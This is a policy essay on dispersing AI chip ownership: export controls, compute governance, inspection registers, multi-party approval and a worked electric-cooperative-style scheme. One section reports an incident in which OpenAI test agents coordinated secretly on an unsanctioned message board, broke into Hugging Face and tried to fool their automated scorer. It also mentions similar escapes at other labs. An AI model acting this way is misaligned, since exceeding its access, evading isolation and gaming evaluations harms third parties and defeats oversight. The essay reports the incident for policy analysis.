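| Refusing or delaying new chips | In use | None at first, but the owner's share shrinks |
| Withholding parts and updates | Possible now | Slow decline over years |
| Restricting whom an owner may serve | In force for Chinese customers | Owner must turn tenants away or get a licence |
| Location checks by software | Required by Nvidia, no start date | Reveals where machines are |
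| Location or inventory checks by law | Before Congress | The same, with legal penalties |
| Chips that stop without a fresh licence | Research only | Could stop them as soon as a licence expired |

### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies couldn't import the best Nvidia chips, so they rented them in other countries. BIS (2026) released a rule in November to stop this, and it took effect on the 19th. Anyone supplying or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

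The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance". A chip's points are its speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For H100s doing 16-bit calculations:

12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

The limit is fewer chips than California's colleges have in CENIC AIR. A company that stayed just under it at one site would need about a year to train a model the size of Kimi K2.5, not counting experiments.

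Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers changes of use after the original sale. An owner who bought chips for local customers and then took on a large Chinese tenant could need a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres that link up to share work count as one, so towns couldn't stay under the limit by pooling small sites into a federation.

Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If they continue to operate without one, they "face future export restrictions". The threat works because they will need more chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable, but a company that needs more chips has a strong reason not to challenge them.

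The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian cooperative would need the US government's permission to buy chips that Amazon could install in Brazil and would only have to report. The rule is aimed at China, but it gives hyperscalers an advantage over local owners in these five countries.

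The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Asian data centres are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The owners keep their machines, but the American developers who already use the most compute may gain operational control of some of them.

The same newspaper has the best early evidence of how the rule affects developers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter expect that gap to grow to a year or more if the company loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and may now have to wait until 2027.

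These are forecasts from unnamed people, made a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot might still keep some access. Z.ai's delay also comes partly from American developers getting better at preventing distillation. Z.ai has meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs like models three or four times its size. The chip rule seems likely to slow these companies considerably, but it's too early to separate its effect from other causes.

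The delay would also affect towns far from China, because these companies publish many of the best open-weight models. If Kimi releases went from every six months to once a year, the newest one would be six months old on average instead of three, and a year old just before its replacement arrived. A rule about data centres in Malaysia could therefore delay the next model for a town in Ohio, even if the town owned all its chips.

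### How far China has replaced foreign chips

China has the strongest reason of any country to build its own supply chain, but it still depends on the existing one. If Huawei's chips were plentiful and good enough, the loss of rented Nvidia chips wouldn't double Moonshot's release interval. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists still-maturing Chinese chip technology among the reasons that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

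Estimates of Chinese AI chip output vary widely. In June 2025 the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while some private estimates were about four times as high. Huawei's main chip at the time had roughly 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, and the world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Huawei's share of the new compute would then have been between 1% and 5%, and it has probably grown since.

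Some of that output wasn't fully Chinese either. Huawei used processors that TSMC had made for an intermediary before TSMC discovered where they were going, and it stockpiled memory from South Korea. Chinese factories can't buy EUV machines, so they print fine circuits in several passes on older ASML machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Chinese engineers reportedly had a prototype EUV machine running in 2025, but it hadn't made a working chip by the end of that year.

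China has replaced foreign chip designers to a useful extent, foreign factories partly, and foreign lithography hardly at all. Smuggling fills some of the gap. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that computers containing the company's chips were still reaching China illegally.

### Whether customers and other countries can push back

A supplier's need for customers limits how badly it can treat them, but Nvidia needs its large customers more than its small ones. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft alone accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and the five hyperscalers together for over 55%. A federation with 30% of the world's compute would probably be Nvidia's largest buyer and could bargain as Microsoft does. A college buying two racks couldn't, because losing its business would barely affect Nvidia's revenue.

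A supplier's wish to sell can restrain its government for a while, but it evidently doesn't guarantee supply once politicians turn against the sale. In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove an earlier chip bill from the defence package. In January 2026 Washington offered a way to sell older H200 chips in China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, including independent testing in the United States and checks on customers. Nvidia has since stopped selling those chips in China and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. In December 2026 the main sponsor of the bill that would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months complained that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now seemed to support it.

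A better argument is that no country controls the whole supply chain. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, Taiwan chips and South Korea memory, so each has some protection against the United States and the others. The MATCH Act, the third bill in the defence package, offers modest support for this argument. It would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines in China and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators replaced a proposed ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission. This would spare some of ASML's business in China, which the company expects to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, but the American government would decide how much.

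These states' threats also take effect at very different speeds. If ASML stopped deliveries, TSMC could keep making chips for years on the machines it has. If TSMC stopped, chip sales would collapse within months. Governments would mostly use this leverage for their own interests. The Dutch government might threaten to stop exports over a tariff on Dutch goods, but it would be very unlikely to do so to help a trust in São Paulo that Nvidia had put last in line for chips.

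Export controls also push buyers to build alternatives, and China's effort could eventually give the world a second full supply chain for chips. That would weaken Washington's hold on all compute owners, including those that have no dispute with it. A Brazilian federation, for example, could get better terms from Nvidia by threatening to buy from Huawei. But Beijing could cut off Huawei's customers just as Washington can cut off Nvidia's, and China has few chips to spare for export.

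### What wide ownership can do in the meantime

CSET concludes that full AI sovereignty is out of reach for most countries, and that the access foreign suppliers provide can be "conditioned, restricted, or revoked". These limits are even tighter for a town. Still, an owner cut off from new chips keeps its service running for several years, long enough to find another supplier, outlast a hostile administration or win a court case.

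A federation's bargaining power fades much sooner. If it tried to restrain the largest developers by refusing to serve them, chip suppliers could stop selling to it and send the new chips to those developers instead.

Spreading chips among many owners can therefore check a hyperscaler, a landlord or a local government much better than it can check Nvidia or the US government. A federation of compute owners might hold out against an AI developer as long as the chip companies stay neutral, which they have some commercial reason to do. It would have little chance against a government that could direct those companies.

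American owners are vulnerable too, even though export controls don't apply to domestic sales. The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to fill government orders before anyone else's. In a shortage, a California college that defied the government could wait as long for its chips as a data centre in Malaysia.

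## Weighing the cost to safety

A government that can delay chip deliveries to a college that defies it can also cut off someone using AI to build a weapon. Many plans for regulating AI depend on this kind of control. Spreading compute among many owners weakens it, but how much depends on where the machines are and who runs them.

### Why regulators watch chips

The standard argument comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, who asked which ingredient of AI a government could realistically control. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, and nobody can recall them once they are public. Chips are physical. Large sites are easy to detect, since 20,000 H100s in one place draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Officials can also count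 chips and measure how much work they do. (It helps, too, that so few companies make the chips, but that stays true whoever owns them afterwards.)

A regulator can therefore identify who could train a powerful model before anyone does, and can withhold compute from a developer that ignores safety rules. Sastry and colleagues think regulating only finished products would come too late for the worst risks, because someone could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could lose control of it inside the company.

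The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that both, like Britain's voluntary system, rely on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent way to check them. So some of the oversight that dispersal might damage already has little practical effect.

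Training compute is also an incomplete guide to danger. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes how progress increasingly comes from using more compute to answer each request. Some specialised models also need little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations. For this reason, the American order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences. But rules about large training runs will still miss some dangerous models, however few people own the chips.

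### Three ways to spread compute

Suppose a thousand trusts own the chips in one registered data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors still have only one building to visit, and regulators can see almost as much as they could if the chips had a single owner. One operator can still stop every machine. But that operator also has most of the operational control, so the arrangement that suits a regulator best may do little to check anyone's power unless the owners' contracts let them stop the machines themselves.

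Many small sites are much harder to oversee. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would fill 200 sites of 100,000 each, or 500,000 clusters the size of the town's, which has about 40. By comparison, just over 700 declared nuclear facilities are under international monitoring, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

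Inspectors could visit a random sample. If they saw 1% of the small sites each year, or 5,000, a single site that broke the rules would have only a 1% chance of a visit. A violation that involved 100 sites would be harder to keep quiet:

chance of at least one visit = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Someone at any of those sites might also report it. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends whistleblowing along with chip tracking, forensic accounting and limits on the compute and memory of unregistered clusters.

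Distributed ownership also makes it harder to withhold compute from a dangerous developer, because nearly every owner has to cooperate. If the owners of 1% of operating compute would rent to anybody, a banned developer could turn to them for 120,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than the minimum size of an EU gigafactory, though training a model on scattered machines would be slower.

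In 2025 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that fears about training across many sites were overstated. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, they reasoned that only around a dozen companies owned enough compute to train frontier models, even counting all their locations, so governments had a short list to watch. That is reassuring about Google running 20 sites, but not about a dispersal scheme, which is meant to make the list longer.

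Decentralised training could go further and leave no organisation in charge of a run. The table compares the three arrangements, assuming that the decentralised system has no coordinator. No existing system has achieved this.

| What a regulator needs to do | Large registered sites with many owners | Many small sites | Decentralised training with no coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the machines | Easy | Expensive | Hard |
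| Measure a run | One operator has the records | Many operators have parts of them | Perhaps nobody has them all |
| Withhold compute | One operator can refuse | Nearly all owners must refuse | New machines can replace those that leave |
| Order a halt | One order | Many orders | Perhaps nobody to receive it |

### When nobody can order a halt

Kryś and colleagues expect both multi-site and decentralised training to make large runs harder to detect. Reporting rules based on a run's size work less well when no single cloud company sees the whole run, so companies would have to share information. Kryś and colleagues also think work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly.

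They also worry that models would become harder to shut down. Publishing a model's parameters already makes this harder, but anyone who wants to run thousands of copies still needs many specialised chips, usually in large data centres where a government can intervene. If a network of independent machines could train and run models with no central authority, there might be no obvious person to hold responsible or place to intervene.

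AI abilities would also spread further. Kryś and colleagues list decentralised training as one of several possible causes of this spread, along with distillation and better algorithms and hardware. Decentralised training would matter most if the companies that now publish open-weight models stopped, because it would give people another way to get them. Towns and colleges would also most want to train a model together in that situation.

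Kryś and colleagues don't conclude that governments should ban decentralised training. Intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised models stay far enough behind the frontier for defences to improve in time. Decentralised runs are still far smaller than frontier runs, so the worry is mostly about the future. Kryś and colleagues also expect compute to stay important, since methods that need less communication don't need fewer chips. And they see benefits beyond spreading power. For example, owners of private data, such as recordings from cars, might let a model learn from it if the data never had to leave their machines.

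People who build these systems are more enthusiastic. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents decentralised training as a direct way to weaken the bottleneck that makes compute useful to regulators. *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* argues that decentralised training would reduce the risk from frontier models, and that the new forms of governance it brings would change that risk substantially.

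That could be right if contributors had a real veto. If a model stopped working when a third of its owners withdrew, any third of them could shut it down. But current networks keep running when owners leave, so the owners have about as little control over them as a regulator does. Decentralised training without a coordinator therefore seems the worst of the three options, since it reduces safety the most and gives the people who own the machines hardly any leverage.

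### Few operators are dangerous too

How dispersal affects safety depends on how many operators have to go wrong before something terrible happens. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance a year of losing control of its AI or falling under the control of someone malicious. The chance that this happens to at least one of *n* operators is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 20 operators, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 18%, and with 1,000 it is practically certain. If one failure is enough to start an epidemic, having more operators is clearly worse. But a ruler who needed most of the world's compute to stay in power would have to capture 11 of the 20, and the chance of that many independent failures in one year is close to zero.

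Neither calculation is realistic. Failures aren't independent if all the operators answer to one government or run the same faulty model, and a town with 16 chips can't do everything that OpenAI can. Still, they show why people who fear a rogue system and people who fear a tyrant can reach opposite conclusions about the same 1,000 owners.

When there are few operators, a government has few people to persuade or threaten. A handful of disputes like the Pentagon's with Anthropic would cover most frontier developers. Sastry and colleagues, who argue for regulating compute, warn that central control over it could entrench the powerful and help them suppress dissent.

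Large laboratories can also have safety failures. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the main week of the incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Their written reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

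The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI, unaware of its own role, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

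In this incident, one well-known company ran the agents and could stop them, which on paper is close to the regulator's ideal. But an operator won't stop its agents if it doesn't realise it should, and an inspector who knew where the chips were still wouldn't have known what the agents were doing. Rules for products on sale wouldn't have applied either, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A separate company, with its own machines and its own reasons to speak up, told the public first.

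Small operators would not necessarily have done better. A college running the same agents would have had less money for monitoring and could easily have missed the same signs. Because OpenAI held the records, it could give METR around 1,300 transcripts, whereas a thousand operators might each have had a fragment. The stronger complaint is that outsiders depended on OpenAI's invitation. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's premises, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes.

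The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has described similar escapes and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, so the problem isn't limited to one careless company. I think this is good evidence for letting outsiders inspect large laboratories, but much weaker evidence for replacing those laboratories with small ones.

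### A register is also a list for confiscation

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. Their draft treaty is nearly the opposite of dispersal. It would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. The town's cluster is two and a half times that size, so the rule would cover it.

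The treaty leaves private ownership intact. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the town might have to move its chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, which would let someone else shut them off. The treaty would also ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so a group of colleges couldn't train a replacement for Kimi K2.5, which took nearly six times that many operations to train.

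Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse such a system, but answer that without it, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. That is a powerful reply if it really is the alternative, but a less convincing reason to gather up machines that only run existing models, which the treaty allows. They would probably accept looser arrangements once inspectors could monitor chips remotely, but the built-in controls for that are still years away.

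A milder plan would leave the machines dispersed and list them in a common register. Sastry and colleagues describe an international version in which chip makers and sellers report every transfer. The draft treaty's register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would be updated at least every 90 days.

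That list gives inspectors everything they need, but it would also give a government everything it needs to plan a seizure. Scher and colleagues write that consolidated chips are "easier to surveil and disable", and suggest that the United States might centralise its chips through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for compensation. A ruler who wanted to break up a federation of owners could use the same list to seize their chips, possibly without compensation.

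The danger is greatest for small owners. A register would reveal little about a 300-megawatt data centre, which anyone can find already, but it would expose town halls with 16 chips in the basement. One compromise is to publish only the total for small sites and have several independent bodies each hold part of the address list. This would slow an emergency search, and a government that could demand Nvidia's sales records could still identify the owners.

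### Where to set the threshold

Leaving small sites off the register altogether protects them better, and Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale compute anyway, mainly to protect privacy. The question is what counts as small. The revoked American order required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, if they also had fast enough connections:

10²⁰ ÷ 990 trillion operations per second per H100 ≈ 101,000 H100s

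The draft treaty's limit is about 6,000 times lower than the American threshold. A trust that held the equal shares of a million people would have about 2,440 H100-equivalents, far below the American threshold but 150 times the treaty's limit.

A high threshold leaves the regulator blind to everything beneath it, and the blind spot grows more dangerous with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. If that continued, a cluster of 40 H100-equivalents could eventually train, in the same time, a model that now takes 100,000:

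ln(100,000 ÷ 40) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 7.1 years

Whether the threshold should fall too depends on the kind of danger. If an ability is harmful only while defenders lack it, a regulator can keep watching the largest runs and ignore the town. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous seven years later, unless defences have improved. An exemption for small owners therefore needs regular review, and each review gives a hostile government a chance to narrow it.

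### Who must agree to a large run

A scheme could require several parties to approve each of the largest runs before it starts. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons, which need more than one authorised person to open. They suggest that the parties might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. A federation of compute owners could also be one. The draft treaty would require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a range that includes Covenant-72B.

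Shared approval keeps one reckless developer or one government from going ahead alone, but it also creates vetoes, much as any 101 of 1,000 owners could stop a cluster that needed 900 signatures. If a run needs approval from seven of nine parties, any three can block it, and if it needs all nine, any one can. Requiring more approvals makes a dangerous run harder to push through, but it also makes a harmless one easier to stop, perhaps to hurt a rival. The approvers would also have to see enough of the plans to judge them, which developers will resist because those plans are valuable secrets.

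Some proposals would build the approval rules into the chips, though nobody yet sells chips that could enforce them. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the power to set such rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to limit vetoes. All the approvers must sign any new rule, and rules expire after a set period, such as three months, but a majority can extend existing rules, so a single holdout can't shut down everyone's machines. A larger group of approvers is harder for one government to abuse, but it takes longer to agree, and its most risk-tolerant member can block any new restriction.

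One option in the same proposal is an operating licence that a chip would need to run. If any one of several major states could sign the licence, they could switch off an owner's machines only if all of them refused to sign. That would protect an unpopular owner well, but it would also let a single lax state keep a dangerous machine running.

For small owners, the most valuable idea in the proposal is a guaranteed minimum. Chips in a small enough cluster would run anything, and certain uses, such as running a model the approvers had confirmed as safe, would stay permitted permanently. A town could keep its assistant even if every approver turned against it. This guarantee would be technically very hard to build into early versions, and the approvers couldn't withdraw permission for a model they had misjudged.

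## Writing rules that keep ownership spread, with one scheme worked through

A guarantee that small clusters will always be allowed to run would protect a town from regulators, but it wouldn't stop the town from selling its machines or leasing them all to Anthropic. Large companies can usually pay more for compute than a small owner gains by keeping it, so ownership or control will tend to drift back to them unless rules slow this. Some of those rules would apply to the small owners and others to the cloud companies.

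### Rules for the owners

A ban on resale would prevent a repeat of Russia's share giveaway in the 1990s, but owners could still raise nearly as much money by signing a 20-year lease with the rent paid up front, or by borrowing against the chips and defaulting. A ban on selling individual chips would also do some harm, because owners need to sell old ones to help pay for new ones. It makes more sense to restrict the sale of a whole cooperative and send the proceeds to other cooperatives, so that members gain nothing personally by voting for a sale. British community interest companies have a similar "asset lock".

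A cap on holdings stops one buyer from buying up many small owners, but the buyer could evade it by using several companies, or by taking over management contracts without buying the machines. The cap should therefore cover the machines a company operates as well as those it owns. The cap also stops struggling owners from merging to cut costs, so they will ask for exemptions.

Limits on long exclusive leases make it easier for owners to regain operational control of their machines. A scheme might cap leases at one year and let owners take the machines back on 30 days' notice. Tenants could respond with automatic renewals and heavy exit penalties. Sitaraman and Narechania describe cloud companies holding on to customers with multi-year contracts and fees for moving data out, and a large tenant could use similar methods on a small owner. Owners might be the first to demand repeal, since tenants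 pay less for chips they could lose on a month's notice.

Member voting lets ordinary owners block a sale that their managers want, if enough of them vote. Alabama's law on electric cooperatives sets the quorum for a members' meeting at 3%. If a compute cooperative with 400,000 members had the same quorum and decided by simple majority, 6,001 people could settle a question for everyone. A sale should need a majority of all members, perhaps in two votes a year apart, although that would make even a sensible sale very difficult.

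Members also need to hear both sides before they vote. In Delaware, 100 members can petition to have the case against a proposition mailed to everyone, mostly at the cooperative's expense, and an independent auditor supervises the vote. Alabama requires disclosures before a cooperative is sold or leased but exempts most deals with other cooperatives. A compute scheme that copied this exemption could shrink from 50 owners to one through a series of friendly mergers.

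A levy earmarked for new chips would keep owners from falling behind just because a legislature left them out of one budget. Companies can avoid a regional levy by building elsewhere, and lawmakers can divert the money or repeal the levy. Borrowing against the income would make repeal harder, because bondholders would sue. In 1977 the US Supreme Court stopped New Jersey from repealing a promise it had made to the bondholders of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey. But the bondholders would then have first claim on money meant for chips.

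### Rules for the cloud companies

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman mainly propose separating cloud computing from the businesses that depend on it. A company could rent out compute or develop models, but not both. Google would have to give up either its cloud or its Gemini models. In a chip shortage, it could then no longer supply its own developers ahead of Anthropic, which rents from it.

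Narechania and Sitaraman's precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred American railroads from carrying goods in which they had an interest, so that they would treat all shippers alike. They argue that separation is easier to enforce than most rules because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. But in 1909 the Supreme Court read the ban narrowly and let a railroad carry coal from a company in which it held shares. A modern version would have to specify whether Amazon may own part of Anthropic.

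Separating chip ownership from model development would keep chip owners from favouring their own models, but it would do little to stop developers from amassing compute by renting it. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the compute they use, so they already largely comply, and a Google cloud business with no models of its own might lease them even more.

Even a separated cloud company can choose its customers. An equal-access duty would require it to serve everyone on the same terms and publish its prices, as regulated railroads and telephone companies did. American antitrust law can't easily impose such a duty. The Supreme Court ruled that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell wholesale internet service to its rivals, so it didn't have to offer them a workable price.

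A cloud company could evade the duty by claiming to be sold out, or by offering its best price only on blocks of 10,000 chips. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that regulators would find this hard to police. Regulators would have to audit prices and service, or wait for complaints from customers, who might be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman would also apply the duty to chip designers and factories while chips are scarce. That could help a college that can prove Nvidia moved it to the back of the queue.

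A legal duty to serve everyone takes away an owner's leverage, which comes from being able to refuse customers, so a dispersal scheme has to limit who bears that duty. It should apply only to owners above a certain size, so that it covers Microsoft but leaves a cooperative free to turn OpenAI away. Large clouds would still need an exception for dangerous customers, and some will probably use it against customers they merely dislike.

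### How electric cooperatives spread across rural America

Rural electric cooperatives are the most encouraging precedent for these rules. In 1930 about one American farm in ten had electricity, compared with nearly nine in ten other homes. *Electrifying Rural America* (Sablik, 2020) reports that private utilities estimated that reaching farms would cost up to $2,000 a mile and doubted they would recover the money. In 1935 the federal government created the Rural Electrification Administration with $100 million to lend. The utilities' proposal exceeded that budget and still fell short of the coverage the government wanted, so the agency turned to cooperatives.

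The Rural Electrification Administration lent to cooperatives at 2% to 3%. Under the 1936 law, they had up to 25 years to repay, according to Living New Deal's *Rural Electrification Administration (REA) (1935)*. The poles and wires served as collateral, so farmers didn't risk their land. The agency also lent money for household wiring and appliances, which gave each cooperative paying customers from the start. Its engineers and bulk purchases brought the cost of a line below $825 a mile.

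Sablik counts 33 electric cooperatives in the country in 1930, while the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Remembering the Electric Cooperative* (2016) counts 46. Within six years of the agency's creation there were 800. Under a model law that the agency drafted for the states, each cooperative was a nonprofit with an elected board and one vote per member. Some power companies fought back with "spite lines", which Gioino says they ran purely to block cooperatives from forming. Even so, borrowers defaulted on less than 1% of the loans.

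Most of these cooperatives still exist. NRECA, their trade association, counts 830 that deliver electricity and 60 larger ones that generate or buy power for them. They serve 42 million people and own about 2.7 million miles of line, 42% of the country's distribution network. There were nearly a thousand in 1967, so they have merged slowly.

The cooperatives are much less independent than those numbers suggest. Their own plants supply only about 40% of the electricity they sell, according to NRECA's *Only Minor Shifts Were Seen in the 2024 Electric Cooperative Fuel Mix* (2026), and they buy the rest. Before 1971, they got virtually all their long-term finance from the federal agency now called the Rural Utilities Service. At the end of 2019, $39.2 billion (42%) of the roughly $93.9 billion in long-term debt they reported still came from that agency, according to CFC, a lender the cooperatives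 set up in 1969 partly because they were unsure of government funding.

Federal loans are still cheap and very long-term. In June 2026 the Federal Financing Bank (2026), a government lender, advanced $335 million to Hoosier Energy, an Indiana power cooperative, at 4.85% until 2056. That rate is nearly a percentage point lower than investors charge on most of the debt behind Anthropic's TPUs. In a USDA (2026) press release, the head of NRECA calls the federal programme the cooperatives' lowest-cost source of finance.

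### Why they lasted, and how compute differs

Electric cooperatives mostly have no competitors. They generally operate in exclusive territories, and most states with retail competition exempt them or let them opt out, according to CFC's 2023 annual report, reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. Compute cooperatives would lack this protection, because a dissatisfied customer could easily switch to ChatGPT. A region could replace some of it by committing its schools, hospitals and offices to buy a fixed amount of service from the cooperatives each year. A company might then offer those schools free AI just as the cooperative opened, much as utilities built spite lines to undercut new electric cooperatives.

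Their equipment also lasts. CFC lends for up to 35 years against assets with useful lives that are generally at least as long. A trust that expects its chips to last four years has to repay much faster. At 4.85% interest, the yearly payment on a $1 billion loan is:

- over 35 years: about $60 million
- over four years: about $281 million

Low-interest loans therefore help buyers of compute much less than they helped builders of power lines. Even if a federal lender charged no interest, the four-year borrower would still owe $250 million a year.

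The cooperatives also defend themselves together. Since 1986, a voluntary fund has given 290 of them more than $28 million, partly to fight takeovers and annexation by other utilities, according to NRECA's *Integrity Fund Helps Oklahoma Co-op Defend Right to Serve*. Compute owners could set up a similar fund cheaply.

The most useful part of the precedent may be how cooperatives gained bargaining power. They bought wholesale electricity from the same private companies that had refused to serve farms, and they had nothing those companies badly needed. But if a company wouldn't agree to reasonable terms, the federal agency was ready to pay for a power plant that the cooperatives would own. Sablik reports that this threat helped lower the cooperatives' costs. Compute owners can also gain leverage by being able to do without a supplier, and they need far fewer machines for this than for a strike.

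### A region of 20 million people

Suppose a region of 20 million people wants to hold 1% of the world's compute and divides the machines among 50 cooperatives with 400,000 members each. Companies had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the region starts with 200,000, or 4,000 per cooperative. Each cooperative needs roughly 4.4 megawatts of power. Existing electric cooperatives would be well suited to host the machines because they already have members, billing systems and power lines. More than 190 of them won federal money for rural broadband in 2021, so they have taken on a new technology before.

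The region adopts these rules:

- Each member has one vote, and selling a cooperative takes a majority of all its members in two votes a year apart.
- The other cooperatives receive the proceeds of any sale.
- Each cooperative keeps a quarter of its compute for services its members choose.
- Leases on the rest last no more than a year, and the cooperative can end them on 30 days' notice.
- No tenant, counted together with its affiliates, may use more than 20% of the region's chip-hours.
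- No company may operate machines for more than five cooperatives.

A shared office negotiates chip prices, but each cooperative signs its own contracts. For registration, the region publishes only its total, and several independent bodies each hold part of the address list.

Holding 1% of AI compute costs the 50 cooperatives together about $10 billion a year at today's level of AI investment, or $500 per resident. Withholding that compute would give them almost no leverage. If all 50 switched off at once, growth elsewhere would replace their compute in about four days. If they stopped buying chips, their share would fall to about 0.06% within three years, and the world could then replace it in six hours.

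The region could instead keep the number of H100-equivalents constant and let its share fall. The $1 million assumed for the town's cluster works out to about $25,000 per H100-equivalent. The costs in the table are based on that price and on replacing a quarter of the fleet each year. They exclude buildings, staff and electricity.

| Plan | Yearly hardware bill per resident | Share of world compute after three years | Time for the world to replace it then | People it could serve then |
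|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 1% of the world total | $500 | 1% | 4 days | Over 1 billion |
| Keep 200,000 H100-equivalents | $63 | 0.06% | 6 hours | About 80 million |
| Keep 50,000 H100-equivalents | $16 | 0.02% | 1.5 hours | About 20 million |

The last column assumes 20 ordinary requests per person per day, at the efficiency of the town's cluster. By that measure, the first plan is far too large. After three years the region would own enough compute for more than 50 times its population, and at today's efficiency the machines would draw about 3.4 gigawatts.

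The middle plan seems the best of the three because it leaves plenty of room for agents and some training, and a levy could plausibly pay for it. If companies spent $10 billion a year on AI data centres in the region, the middle plan would need a levy of 12.5% and the smallest a levy of 3%. Holding 1% of the world's compute would need a levy of 100%.

Rent could also cover the bill. At October 2026's price of $2.74 per chip-hour, leasing out half of the 200,000 chips would bring in up to $2.4 billion a year, almost twice the hardware cost. Members would like the money, but within a few years the region's budget might depend on it. The 20% limit means losing any one tenant would hurt the cooperatives without ruining them, though they would have to turn down good offers to stay within it.

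### What happens if a provider cuts the region off

Suppose most of the region's schools, clinics and offices use OpenAI's models, and OpenAI stops serving them, perhaps because of a government order. The cooperatives' reserved quarter is 50,000 H100-equivalents. Running a daily assistant for all 20 million residents takes about 49,000 of those, so the reserve is just enough for ordinary requests on the first day.

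It works that quickly only if the cooperatives already have copies of good open-weight models on their own disks and local software that can switch models. Storing the models is easy enough, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fit on a single ordinary hard drive. To make switching possible, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common interface across providers, so that a program written for one company's model could send its requests to another's. Without a common interface, a clinic might have the compute and the model but still spend months rewriting its software.

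The region also has to decide in advance which services come first. Emergency calls, hospital records and benefit payments might get guaranteed capacity, with schools next and then everyone else. Agents would have to wait, because a few thousand of them could use up the margin. Over the next 30 days, the cooperatives could recall leased machines and add up to 150,000 H100-equivalents.

The replacement service would be somewhat worse, since open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. A hospital would also have to test a new model before trusting it with patients. Running public services on the cooperatives' machines for a day each year, as a drill, would reveal many failures before they mattered.

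The division into 50 cooperatives makes the service hard to stop. Any 13 of them would have enough machines for everyone's ordinary requests, if they recalled their leases and agreed to share. If the region lost access to new chips and 17% of its machines broke down each year, a deliberately high rate, it would still have about 114,000 H100-equivalents after three years.

The scheme would give the region much less protection against its own national government, which could seize the machines or order them shut down. Fifty boards in 50 places would slow a seizure and make it more public, but they couldn't prevent it.

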